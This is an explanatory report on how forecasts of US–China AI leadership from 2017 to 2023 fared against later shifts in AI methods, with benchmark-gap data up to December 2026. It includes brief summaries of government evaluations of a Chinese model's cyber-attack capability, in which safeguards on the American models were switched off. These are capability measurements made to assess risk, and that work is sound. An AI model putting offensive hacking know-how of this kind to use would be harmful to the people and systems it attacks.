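# How well assessments of national AI leadership anticipated changes in AI methods, 2017 to 2026

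## What the assessments tried to forecast and how to judge them

Between 2017 and 2023, government commissions, think tanks and scholars published many reports on which country led the world in artificial intelligence (AI), most of them comparing the United States with China. These strategic assessments compare countries' strength in a technology and make explicit or implied claims about how the technology will develop. AI leadership has no agreed measure. Assessors have counted models, research papers, money, chips, data and users, and these counts can rank countries differently. The dominant way of building AI also changed after many of the reports appeared, so readers must now check claims made with one kind of AI in mind against another.

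### AlphaGo, the Chinese plan and the American response

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a board game far more complex than chess. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Quartz relayed the account of two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government and thought the defeats had played a role in the plan. In 2020 Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, called Lee's defeat a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

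AlphaGo probably raised the priority of work that Chinese ministries had already begun. In May 2016, Chinese officials posted the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later translated. The plan was meant to carry out State Council guidance issued in 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

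The State Council's 2017 plan set goals in three steps, each with a target size for the AI industry in Chinese renminbi (RMB). An English version is available in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017).

| Year | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
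| 2025 | some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

The drafters claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in papers and patents, but they admitted that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. They also made open-source sharing a basic principle.

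The plan's translators warned against reading too much into it. Their accompanying commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), described the plan as "not a moonshot" because a moonshot has one clear objective, while the State Council had issued a long wish list, parts of it there to soothe rival ministries. The translators also doubted that leadership in AI in general meant much, since a company that excels at processing Chinese may have nothing to sell in other languages.

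Many Americans still read the plan as a challenge. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) covered it under the heading "China declares AI war with U.S." In November 2017 Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of an advisory board to the Pentagon, told an audience at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that this was America's own Sputnik moment. President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in 2019, and Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which published its final report in 2021. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, estimated that Chinese venture capital provided 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, ahead of the United States for the first time.

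The main assessments, in order of date, were these:

- **August 2017.** Creemers, Triolo and colleagues published their commentary on the Chinese plan.
- **November 2017.** Schmidt gave his CNAS talk, the source of the most repeated dates in the debate.
- **December 2017.** Gregory Allen, in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, warned that the United States might lose its lead.
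- **2018.** Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, sorted China's obstacles by difficulty. Jeffrey Ding compared national capabilities in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, and Lee published his book *AI Superpowers*.
- **2019.** The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence extrapolated paper counts. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, questioned what such counts can show.
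- **2020.** Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020), in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, compared the two countries input by input for CSET. Allison and Schmidt wrote their Belfer Center paper.
- **2021.** The NSCAI reported. Uber, in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a monograph for the National Intelligence University with information to December 2020, surveyed several published rankings and placed China second overall.
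- **2023.** The Australian Strategic Policy Institute launched a tracker that ranks countries by highly cited research, and Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans were overrating China's language models.

### How the method of building AI changed

The assessors of 2017 were mostly thinking of image and speech recognition. To build an image recognition system, people label a large set of photographs, and a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, guesses the labels. A training procedure adjusts the parameters after each mistake. The approach took off in 2012, when a network trained on more than a million labelled photographs won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin. It worked best for whoever had the most examples, which favoured companies whose products had many users. Commentators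 therefore counted China's population as an asset. Quartz, for example, pointed to the nearly 900 million users of the messaging app WeChat. In his CNAS talk, Schmidt also said that the algorithms needed a great deal of training data, though he added "at least today".

Large language models depend on different resources. They learn by predicting the next word across vast amounts of text, so nobody has to label the data. Developers call this stage pretraining, and afterwards they adapt the model to answer questions and do tasks. In June 2017, weeks before the Chinese plan, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all these models. Developers then found that results improved steadily as they used larger models, more text and more compute, meaning the amount of calculation and the chips that supply it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.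 ChatGPT brought the method to the public in November 2022. The scarce resources were now advanced chips, the money to buy them and engineers who could run thousands of chips as one machine. Shopping and payment records from phone apps helped much less.

A further change came with reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Developers train a pretrained model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. This requires a strong starting model, compute to generate the attempts, many problems with checkable answers, and know-how, which spreads quickly once a developer publishes a working recipe. Followers can cut their costs further by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek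 surprised many American observers with a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download.

None of the assessors listed above had seen a reasoning model, and most wrote before ChatGPT. There were hints, though, that AI might come to need less human data. Imbrie and colleagues advised readers to watch for research that would reduce the field's reliance on massive data. They also described AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing against itself. In the same talk in which he stressed training data, Schmidt described a Go program that had learned the game "from zero" in seven days. The AlphaGo that beat Lee had first trained on records of human games. Its self-taught successors needed none, which was evidence that some kinds of AI could do without huge collections of human data, but few people drew that lesson.

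Chinese planners allowed for a change of method by giving priority to basic research that might bring "paradigmatic change in AI". Their topics included unsupervised learning (learning without labels) and natural language understanding, both close to what language models turned out to need. But they also listed swarm intelligence, brain-inspired intelligence and human-machine hybrids. A list that long was likely to include something that succeeded, so the planners deserve only modest credit for foresight.

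Ish and colleagues searched 60 years of paper abstracts for AI keywords and found that research in both countries had already shifted abruptly towards neural networks around 1990. Their data cover only English-language papers, and they chose keywords based on the field in 2018 and 2019, so the results for the early years are shaky. Still, the change reached both countries at about the same time, which suggests that a new method need not stay in the country where it starts.

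### Separating forecasts from everything else

Only some parts of a strategic assessment are forecasts. Other parts describe the present (Uber's ranking of China as second overall), set goals (the State Council's 2030 target) or make recommendations (Schmidt's call for more research money and looser immigration rules). Imbrie and colleagues made a forecast when they judged that advances in algorithms were unlikely to give either country a durable advantage, although this judgment appears in a summary of the current situation.

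Confusing these is harmful because the forecasters often had policy goals or financial interests. Fortune (2020) reported that CNAS was urging the government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research by 2025, while the White House had promised $2 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2022. It also noted that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups and held a large stake in Alphabet, and suggested that he and some politicians were stoking fears of Chinese dominance. Forecasters with such interests may still be right, but an alarming date used to support a budget request needs checking separately from the request.

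Researchers who score intelligence forecasts also start by separating forecasts from other judgments. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this for about six years of reports from one intelligence unit, then asked subject experts what had happened. Of 1,514 forecasts with numeric probabilities, 94 per cent fell on the right side of fifty-fifty. AI assessments should not be expected to match this record, because these analysts gave probabilities and mostly looked no more than a year ahead. Even so, about a fifth of their numeric forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and roughly 16 per cent of all their forecasts contained words such as "could" or "might", which the researchers found too imprecise to convert into numbers.

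### The scoring method

To score a forecast, break it into four parts:

- **Subject:** who will do what, and by which measure.
- **Date:** when the claim falls due.
- **Condition:** what must hold for the forecast to apply, such as "if current trends do not change".
- **Assumed method:** the kind of AI the forecaster had in mind, and therefore the resource the forecaster expected to matter.

Each claim then gets one of four marks. A claim is *borne out* if the stated thing happened by the date while the condition held, and *not borne out* if the condition held and the thing did not happen. It is *still open* if the date has not come, or if the condition failed, because the claim was then never tested. It is *too vague to score* if reasonable readers could reach opposite verdicts from the same facts. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that a loosely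 worded forecast can still be judged when every sensible reading of it gives the same verdict. Among his examples, a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather prediction between 1972 and 1988 leaves open how accurate a reliable forecast has to be.

A forecast's score does not depend on the AI method it assumed, but the assumption helps explain the score. A forecaster who correctly predicted which country would lead, but expected its consumer data to be the reason, was right by luck.

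This report keeps the conditions attached to forecasts when scoring them, but other scorers have removed them. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They dropped anything vague or undated, and reduced statements of the form "if research Z succeeds, X will be available" to "X will be available". Ten experts then marked each statement from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and rated overall accuracy as quite high. Removing the conditions did little harm there, because the question was whether a technology would exist anywhere in the world. Assessments of AI leadership concern which country gets there first, and their conditions are often the policies that the author hoped to change. Removing those conditions turns a warning into an unconditional prediction. Partial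 credit is a smaller problem, because a mark of 0.5 doesn't show which part of a claim was right. Splitting a compound claim and marking each part is clearer.

### A worked example: "China will lead AI"

The sentence has a subject but no measure, date or condition, so it is too vague to score. The versions circulating around 2017 were more specific, and they show how a goal became a forecast as people repeated it.

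In CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Schmidt said he had read the Chinese strategy and that under it China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the industries of AI by 2030. He pointed out that this was the Chinese government's own statement. His summary claimed more than the plan, which for 2025 promised world-leading levels only in "some technologies and applications". Press reports departed further from the plan. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the 2025 date as Schmidt's own forecast, with no condition in the headline. The Military.com article *Google Exec* (2017) said China would pass the United States in seven years "if America doesn't change its mindset". In December, Allen wrote in the opening that CNAS (2017) reprinted that China had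 announced it would lead the world by 2025, five years earlier than the date in the plan.

Schmidt made a forecast of his own that day, when a listener asked about the next five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue and that China would catch up very fast. "So, in five years we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly," he said, adding that it was hard to see China having passed the United States by then.

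| Claim | Date | Condition | Assumed method | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "China will lead AI" | none | none | none | too vague to score |
| China passes the US in AI, as in Defense One's headline | about 2025 | none | none | too vague to score: papers and models give different answers |
| The same claim, narrowed to the strongest models | end of 2025 | none | none | not borne out |
| China passes the US, as in *Google Exec* | about 2024 | America keeps its "mindset" | none | too vague to score: nobody can tell whether a mindset changed |
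| Schmidt's own forecast that China would not have passed the US, in CNAS's transcript | November 2022 | none | learning from large data sets | borne out |
| Schmidt's "same level, possibly" | November 2022 | none | learning from large data sets | too vague to score |
| China as the "primary AI innovation center", in the State Council plan | 2030 | none | many, including methods not yet invented | a goal; still open |

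Schmidt's cautious answer held up, though newspapers ignored it. American companies clearly had the strongest language models by November 2022 and kept that lead through 2025. Meanwhile, his assumption about data had become much less convincing, so he was right about the ranking without foreseeing what would decide it.

The plan's industry targets look more exact than the talk of leadership, but they depend on what officials count as the core AI industry. Uber observed that Chinese industries often meet such numeric goals and that the goals may reward quantity over quality. The Allen Institute's 2019 forecast, which Imbrie and colleagues quote, is a better example of a checkable claim. The forecast was that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of AI papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025. This specifies the subject, measure and dates, but leaves unstated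 the condition that the trends continue.

### Why warnings are hard to score

The subtitle of Allen's article warned that "Absent new funding and a strategic vision", the United States might lose. A warning like this is a forecast whose author hopes the condition will not be met. If the government acts and the bad outcome does not happen, the forecast will look wrong even though it was never tested. The intelligence scholar Mary McCarthy, quoted in Ikani (2025), *Beyond the binary*, wrote that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". The sociologist Robert Merton had already listed public predictions in 1936 among the reasons why events turn out differently from what people expect, as Mica (2015) recounts in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*. Similarly, the Year 2000 computer bug broke little, and people still argue over whether the fear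 was excessive or the repairs worked.

The same reasoning lets any forecaster whose prediction fails claim that someone acted on the warning. That claim needs evidence that the recommended response happened, at about the recommended size, and that it could have produced the outcome.

The evidence on the American warnings of 2017 is mixed. The executive order and the commission did follow, but the $2 billion a year that the White House promised was far short of the $25 billion that CNAS wanted, so it is unclear whether Allen's condition, "absent new funding", held. The later American lead in language models also owed more to private spending than to federal research budgets, and Schmidt had noted in 2017 that the private sector was paying for the boom. It is therefore hard to credit the warnings with preserving the lead or to call them refuted, so the fair mark is "still open".

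Ikani avoids this dilemma by grading a warning separately on whether the analysis was accurate, whether the message reached decision-makers in time, and whether they took it seriously. American intelligence warned correctly in early 2022 that Russia might invade Ukraine, and the Biden administration believed it. Ikani counts this as a success although the invasion went ahead. For AI assessments, the criterion relevant to forecasting is the accuracy of the analysis. Readers can often check it even when the predicted outcome never came, by asking whether the author identified the resource that later proved decisive.

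A warning can also change the behaviour of the country it is about. Imbrie and colleagues observed in 2020 that China had become more determined to build its own technology after Washington placed trade restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. They cautioned that overusing export controls, which limit sales of advanced technology abroad, could end up helping foreign competitors. In October 2022 the United States greatly extended its controls on advanced chips for China. Earlier forecasts of Chinese progress had assumed a supply of chips that the new controls then reduced, partly in response to warnings about that progress.

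## What happened: the measured gap between American and Chinese models

American companies have had the strongest publicly known language models in every year since 2020. Their lead reached 14 months at its widest, shrank to almost nothing on one popular ranking in February 2025, and was probably between four and eight months for most of 2026. In December 2026 it looked wide again on a newly rebuilt index. Some forecasts get the same verdict on all of these measures, but for others, especially forecasts of "parity", the verdict depends heavily on the measure used, because evaluators designed the measures very differently.

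### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-R1

The main measurements start in 2023, so release dates and model sizes are the best guide to the early years. OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Eleven months later Huawei announced PanGu-α, with 200 billion, and in June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion. Parameter count is a poor measure of ability, so these larger models don't show that China was ahead. Wu Dao 2.0 used only part of its network for each word, and neither it nor PanGu-α became a product that people compared with ChatGPT. Baidu launched its answer to ChatGPT, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

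Systematic data on the gap begin in 2023. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, American developers built every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Some Chinese experts describe a larger change. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told the state-owned newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek and two to three months behind afterwards. Both numbers fall outside the range Epoch measured, although Zhang may have been thinking of the years before 2023.

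DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Users rated the two companies' models almost equally, and this is the moment most people remember when they talk about China catching up.

### What a 2.7% gap on Arena means

The ratings come from Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the scores of the best American and Chinese models since May 2023, when the United States led by a wide margin. In February 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 1,405 and R1 scored 1,400, a gap of 0.4%. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese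 model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7%. Stanford HAI concluded from this that the performance gap had "effectively closed".

Stanford HAI's percentage is misleading. It matches 39 points divided by the lower score, 1,464, but the zero point of an Elo-type scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the votes would stay the same, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the percentage gap would rise to 8.4%. Stanford HAI even gives two percentages, 3.3% and 3.4%, for the same 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models, apparently because one calculation divides by the higher score and the other by the lower.

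The difference in points can be turned into something real. If a model leads another by *d* points, the chance that a user prefers its answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

By this formula, a 39-point lead means users would choose the American model's answer about 56% of the time, leaving ties aside. R1's five-point gap in February 2025 gives 50.7%, close to a coin toss. GPT-4's 174-point lead over the best open-weight model in May 2023 gives about 73%.

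Even the 56% figure needs careful interpretation. Visitors to Arena ask many everyday questions that any good model answers well, which pulls the result towards 50%. Stanford HAI also reports an argument by Singh and colleagues (2025) that developers can test model variants privately and learn from the platform's data, so a high rating may partly reflect practice on Arena. Arena measures what people like in a short exchange, which is weak evidence of whether a model can repair a large program without help.

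### Lags measured in months

To test models on harder work, evaluators give them tasks with checkable answers. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the US standards institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). Some of its test results follow.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
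|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, contest mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private, abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench, moving programs to another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 39 |

CAISI converted such results into a gap in months using item response theory, a technique from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the table of successes and failures, then rescaled the abilities so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and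 GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 times in 100. DeepSeek V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The eight-month lag is an average across hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, which CAISI weighted equally. The gap in these fields ranges from nothing to very large. The models were near parity in contest mathematics, while the lag in hacking was probably longer than eight months.

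In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and included several that DeepSeek had left out, two of which the public cannot see in full. It also ran the model itself on AI chips in the cloud and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a faulty set-up an unlikely explanation for the difference. NIST lists helping to advance American leadership in AI among CAISI's official tasks, so a sceptic might still expect it to favour American models, but choosing the tests in advance is a reasonable answer to that suspicion. Epoch, which has no such task, found a similar average gap of seven months.

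Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, illustrates Epoch AI's method. It scored 151.6 in a table Epoch published later that spring, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. The first American model in that table to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it was released. The estimate is rough because Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 is near the bottom of that interval, and GPT-5.5, released eight months later, is near the top.

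Epoch also found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This shorter lag compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, though people often quote it as if it described China. In 2023 the leading open-weight models were American or European. By 2026 they were mostly Chinese, but ByteDance and Alibaba kept some of their strongest models closed, and American companies also published open weights. The lag between open and closed models is therefore fair evidence about China in 2026 but poor evidence for 2023.

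The lag is longer in hacking. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in that field. The UK's AI Security Institute compared an earlier model, GLM-5.2, with American releases and found it four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on long ones. Open-weight models of 2025 were six to ten months behind. Both estimates suggest that Chinese models are weakest at long, unsupervised work.

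### Kimi K3: one model, several verdicts

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights. Within a week, evaluators had published verdicts on it that seemed to conflict. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means writing the part of a program that users see. On Arena's general text ranking, K3 finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost 40% less.

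Moonshot's own results were more mixed. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), which averages many tests into an index, ranked K3 third in the world with 57 points, behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.

A week after the launch, the British and American government institutes published a joint test of hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning full control over what the attacked program does, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network that takes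 a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and only a few closed models had completed it before.

The institutes called the work preliminary, and it covers one field. They also switched off the safeguards on the American models, which made those models stronger than the versions the public can use. The results don't contradict Axios, because K3 was close to the frontier in making web pages but well behind it in breaking into computers, and a headline about "the lead" could describe only one of these gaps.

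### Percentage gaps and the change in December

Investors mostly heard about a different series, in which Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, compares the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the gap was 3%. *最新报告* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha, gave the underlying scores as 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's. Three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

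LiveBench scores have a true zero, so percentage comparisons make more sense there than on Arena. Near the top of the scale, though, the percentage gap still depends heavily on whether it is calculated from points scored or points lost. The American model fell 16.6 points short of a perfect score and the Chinese model 18.9, about 14% more. Bloomberg's analyst, Robert Lea, called DeepSeek's performance comparable with the leaders' and warned that such rankings change.

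The trend in the measured gap changed direction within weeks, at least on another index. In late October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with more real software engineering, research tasks and private tests. By early December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each had 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, ranking twelfth. These figures come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; Qi, 2026), an essay by a Chinese AI entrepreneur. Qi adds that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version of the index.

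The 18-point gap in December is therefore not comparable with K3's three-point gap in July. Part of the difference comes from new American models and part from harder tests, but nobody has published how much comes from each. Qi thinks the new tests exposed a gap that the old ones had hidden, because a model's value now lies more in long independent work than in answering questions. CAISI's results are consistent with this view. American and Chinese models score almost the same on contest mathematics, where scores are already near the maximum, but differ by 33 points or more on tasks that no model has mastered.

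*Public and private tests.* Developers can train on public tests, sometimes without meaning to, and can choose which results to publish. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. The analysis, by people who run a private test themselves, also noted that private tests may overstate the gap. Testers often use outside companies to run Chinese models, so that the questions do not leak, and those companies may run the models badly.

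### Choosing a measure for the forecasts

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software. One of its reports contains three very different figures, which can all be true. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites the report for its four-month gap. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* quotes a gap of 3% "by some measures" from the same report. According to Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out jobs from a computer's command line, and the best open model scored 67.9%.

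| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | best Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | best Chinese and American models, users' votes | 39 points (56 votes in 100) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, nine tests | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months on average |
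| Mozilla, as in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight and American models | 4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, as in Guancha | October 2026 | best Chinese and American models on LiveBench | 3% |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, as in Qi | December 2026 | best Chinese and American models, rebuilt index | 18 points (47 and 65) |

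Percentages are the least useful of these measures for scoring forecasts, because they depend on the scale and shrink as models approach full marks. A lag in months has a plain meaning on any test, but it does not reflect the wider gap in ability that opens when the leader speeds up and a follower stays seven months behind.

Muehlhauser's test for scoring a loose claim is whether it gets the same verdict on every measure, and several forecasts meet it. On all of these measures, the claim that China would have the strongest models by the end of 2025 fails, and a claim that China would stay within about a year of the frontier holds from 2025 onwards. A forecast of parity that named no measure is too vague to score, because Arena's votes showed near-parity in February 2025 while Epoch and CAISI never found parity.

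### Users, prices and money

A country can also lead in how widely its models are used, and China clearly does so for open-weight models. Mozilla found that in February 2026 developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more often than the next eight model families combined. OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, publishes how much text each model handles, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text usually shorter than a word. According to China Daily, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens over 30 days to early October 2026, more than any other model on the service. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion, and models from Tencent and Xiaomi were also among the ten most used.

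These numbers overstate Chinese models' share of use worldwide, because OpenRouter attracts price-conscious developers and doesn't count people who use ChatGPT on their phones or companies with direct contracts with Anthropic or Google. Even the share for open models as a group is uncertain. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* gives Mozilla's figure as a third of all tokens, but the summary site NeuronFeed's headline on the same report gave it as a majority of "production" tokens. Open models can also be hard to run. NeuronFeed reports that Kimi K3 needs at least eight servers with eight AI chips each, which most people who can download it don't have.

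Price explains much of the demand. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched leading proprietary models at one-sixth to one-half of the price. CAISI made a narrower comparison, between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini, the small American model closest to it in ability, and found a much smaller cost advantage. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

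American companies can also erode the Chinese advantage on price. In July Artificial Analysis reported that GLM-5.2, at $0.32 a task, had been the cheapest model at its level of ability. Within a week OpenAI offered the same level for $0.21 and Meta for $0.26. Qi now sees OpenAI and Google competing on cost as well as ability, which threatens Chinese companies' main selling point.

China has more companies close to the frontier than its best scores suggest. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026, in *Fortune*) set three American champions against a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Far fewer of them are at the frontier. In July, Artificial Analysis counted six companies with a model above 50 points, two of which, Moonshot and Z.ai, were Chinese. Still, a forecast that tied China's progress to one company would have gone wrong quickly, because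 the leading Chinese developer kept changing. DeepSeek led in early 2025, and by November CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

The difference is largest in private investment. Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. These totals leave out Chinese state funding, so the true ratio is smaller. Even so, anyone forecasting the model gap from investment alone would have expected the American lead to be much longer than some months.

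### Models the public cannot test

Every comparison above covers models that outsiders can use, which sometimes excludes the strongest American models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In mid-June, Anthropic's Fable 5 topped the Artificial Analysis ranking with 60 points but was unavailable, so the best model customers could use had 56. Epoch's table lists the AI co-mathematician, an unreleased Google DeepMind system, without a score.

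Chinese companies presumably delay releasing models too, but no outsider knows how their delays compare with those of American companies. If American companies wait longer, the true gap is wider than the published lags. The error could matter more than it did in 2023, because companies now use their best models to help build the next ones. Qi cites an estimate by the American evaluator METR that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because the company uses AI heavily in its own research. Qi fears that using AI to build better AI could turn a steady lag into a growing one, but concedes that the evidence does not yet show this happening.

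## Government commissions and expert panels

Government commissions and expert panels judge which country leads in AI by gathering well-placed people, hearing evidence and publishing what the group can agree on. The most prominent American example was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in a defence act for the 2019 fiscal year. The commissioners delivered their final report in March 2021. Their forecasts were most accurate on chips and computing power, and least accurate where they assumed that researchers had already found the main method of building AI.

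### Members, methods and sources

Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The commission's *Final Report* lists the others, who included Andrew Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google. Most of the rest, including Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, came from research institutes, venture capital and government.

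The report's *Preface* describes how the commissioners worked. They held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. They and their staff took part in hundreds of discussions. Their two guiding principles were "the need for action" and transparency. They issued recommendations along the way because assessing AI at a single moment was like "trying to catch lightning in a bottle". They approved the final report unanimously on 1 March 2021, as Datanami reported in *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

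The commissioners collected informed opinion, but their comparison of the two countries relied mostly on other people's research, which they did not always check. According to a footnote in the January 2021 *Draft Final Report*, 39 per cent of foreign students turned down American universities in 2018 and stayed at home, while 59 per cent turned them down and went to another country. That would mean 98 per cent of foreign students turned America down. Presumably the percentages describe only students who had already declined an offer.

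### Eight claims and their marks

The claims below come from the draft, the final report and its opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, by Schmidt and Work.

| Claim | Source | Due | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| China could pass the US in AI "if current trends do not change" | final report | March 2031 | still open |
| AI "is not a strategic surprise" | draft | none | too vague to score |
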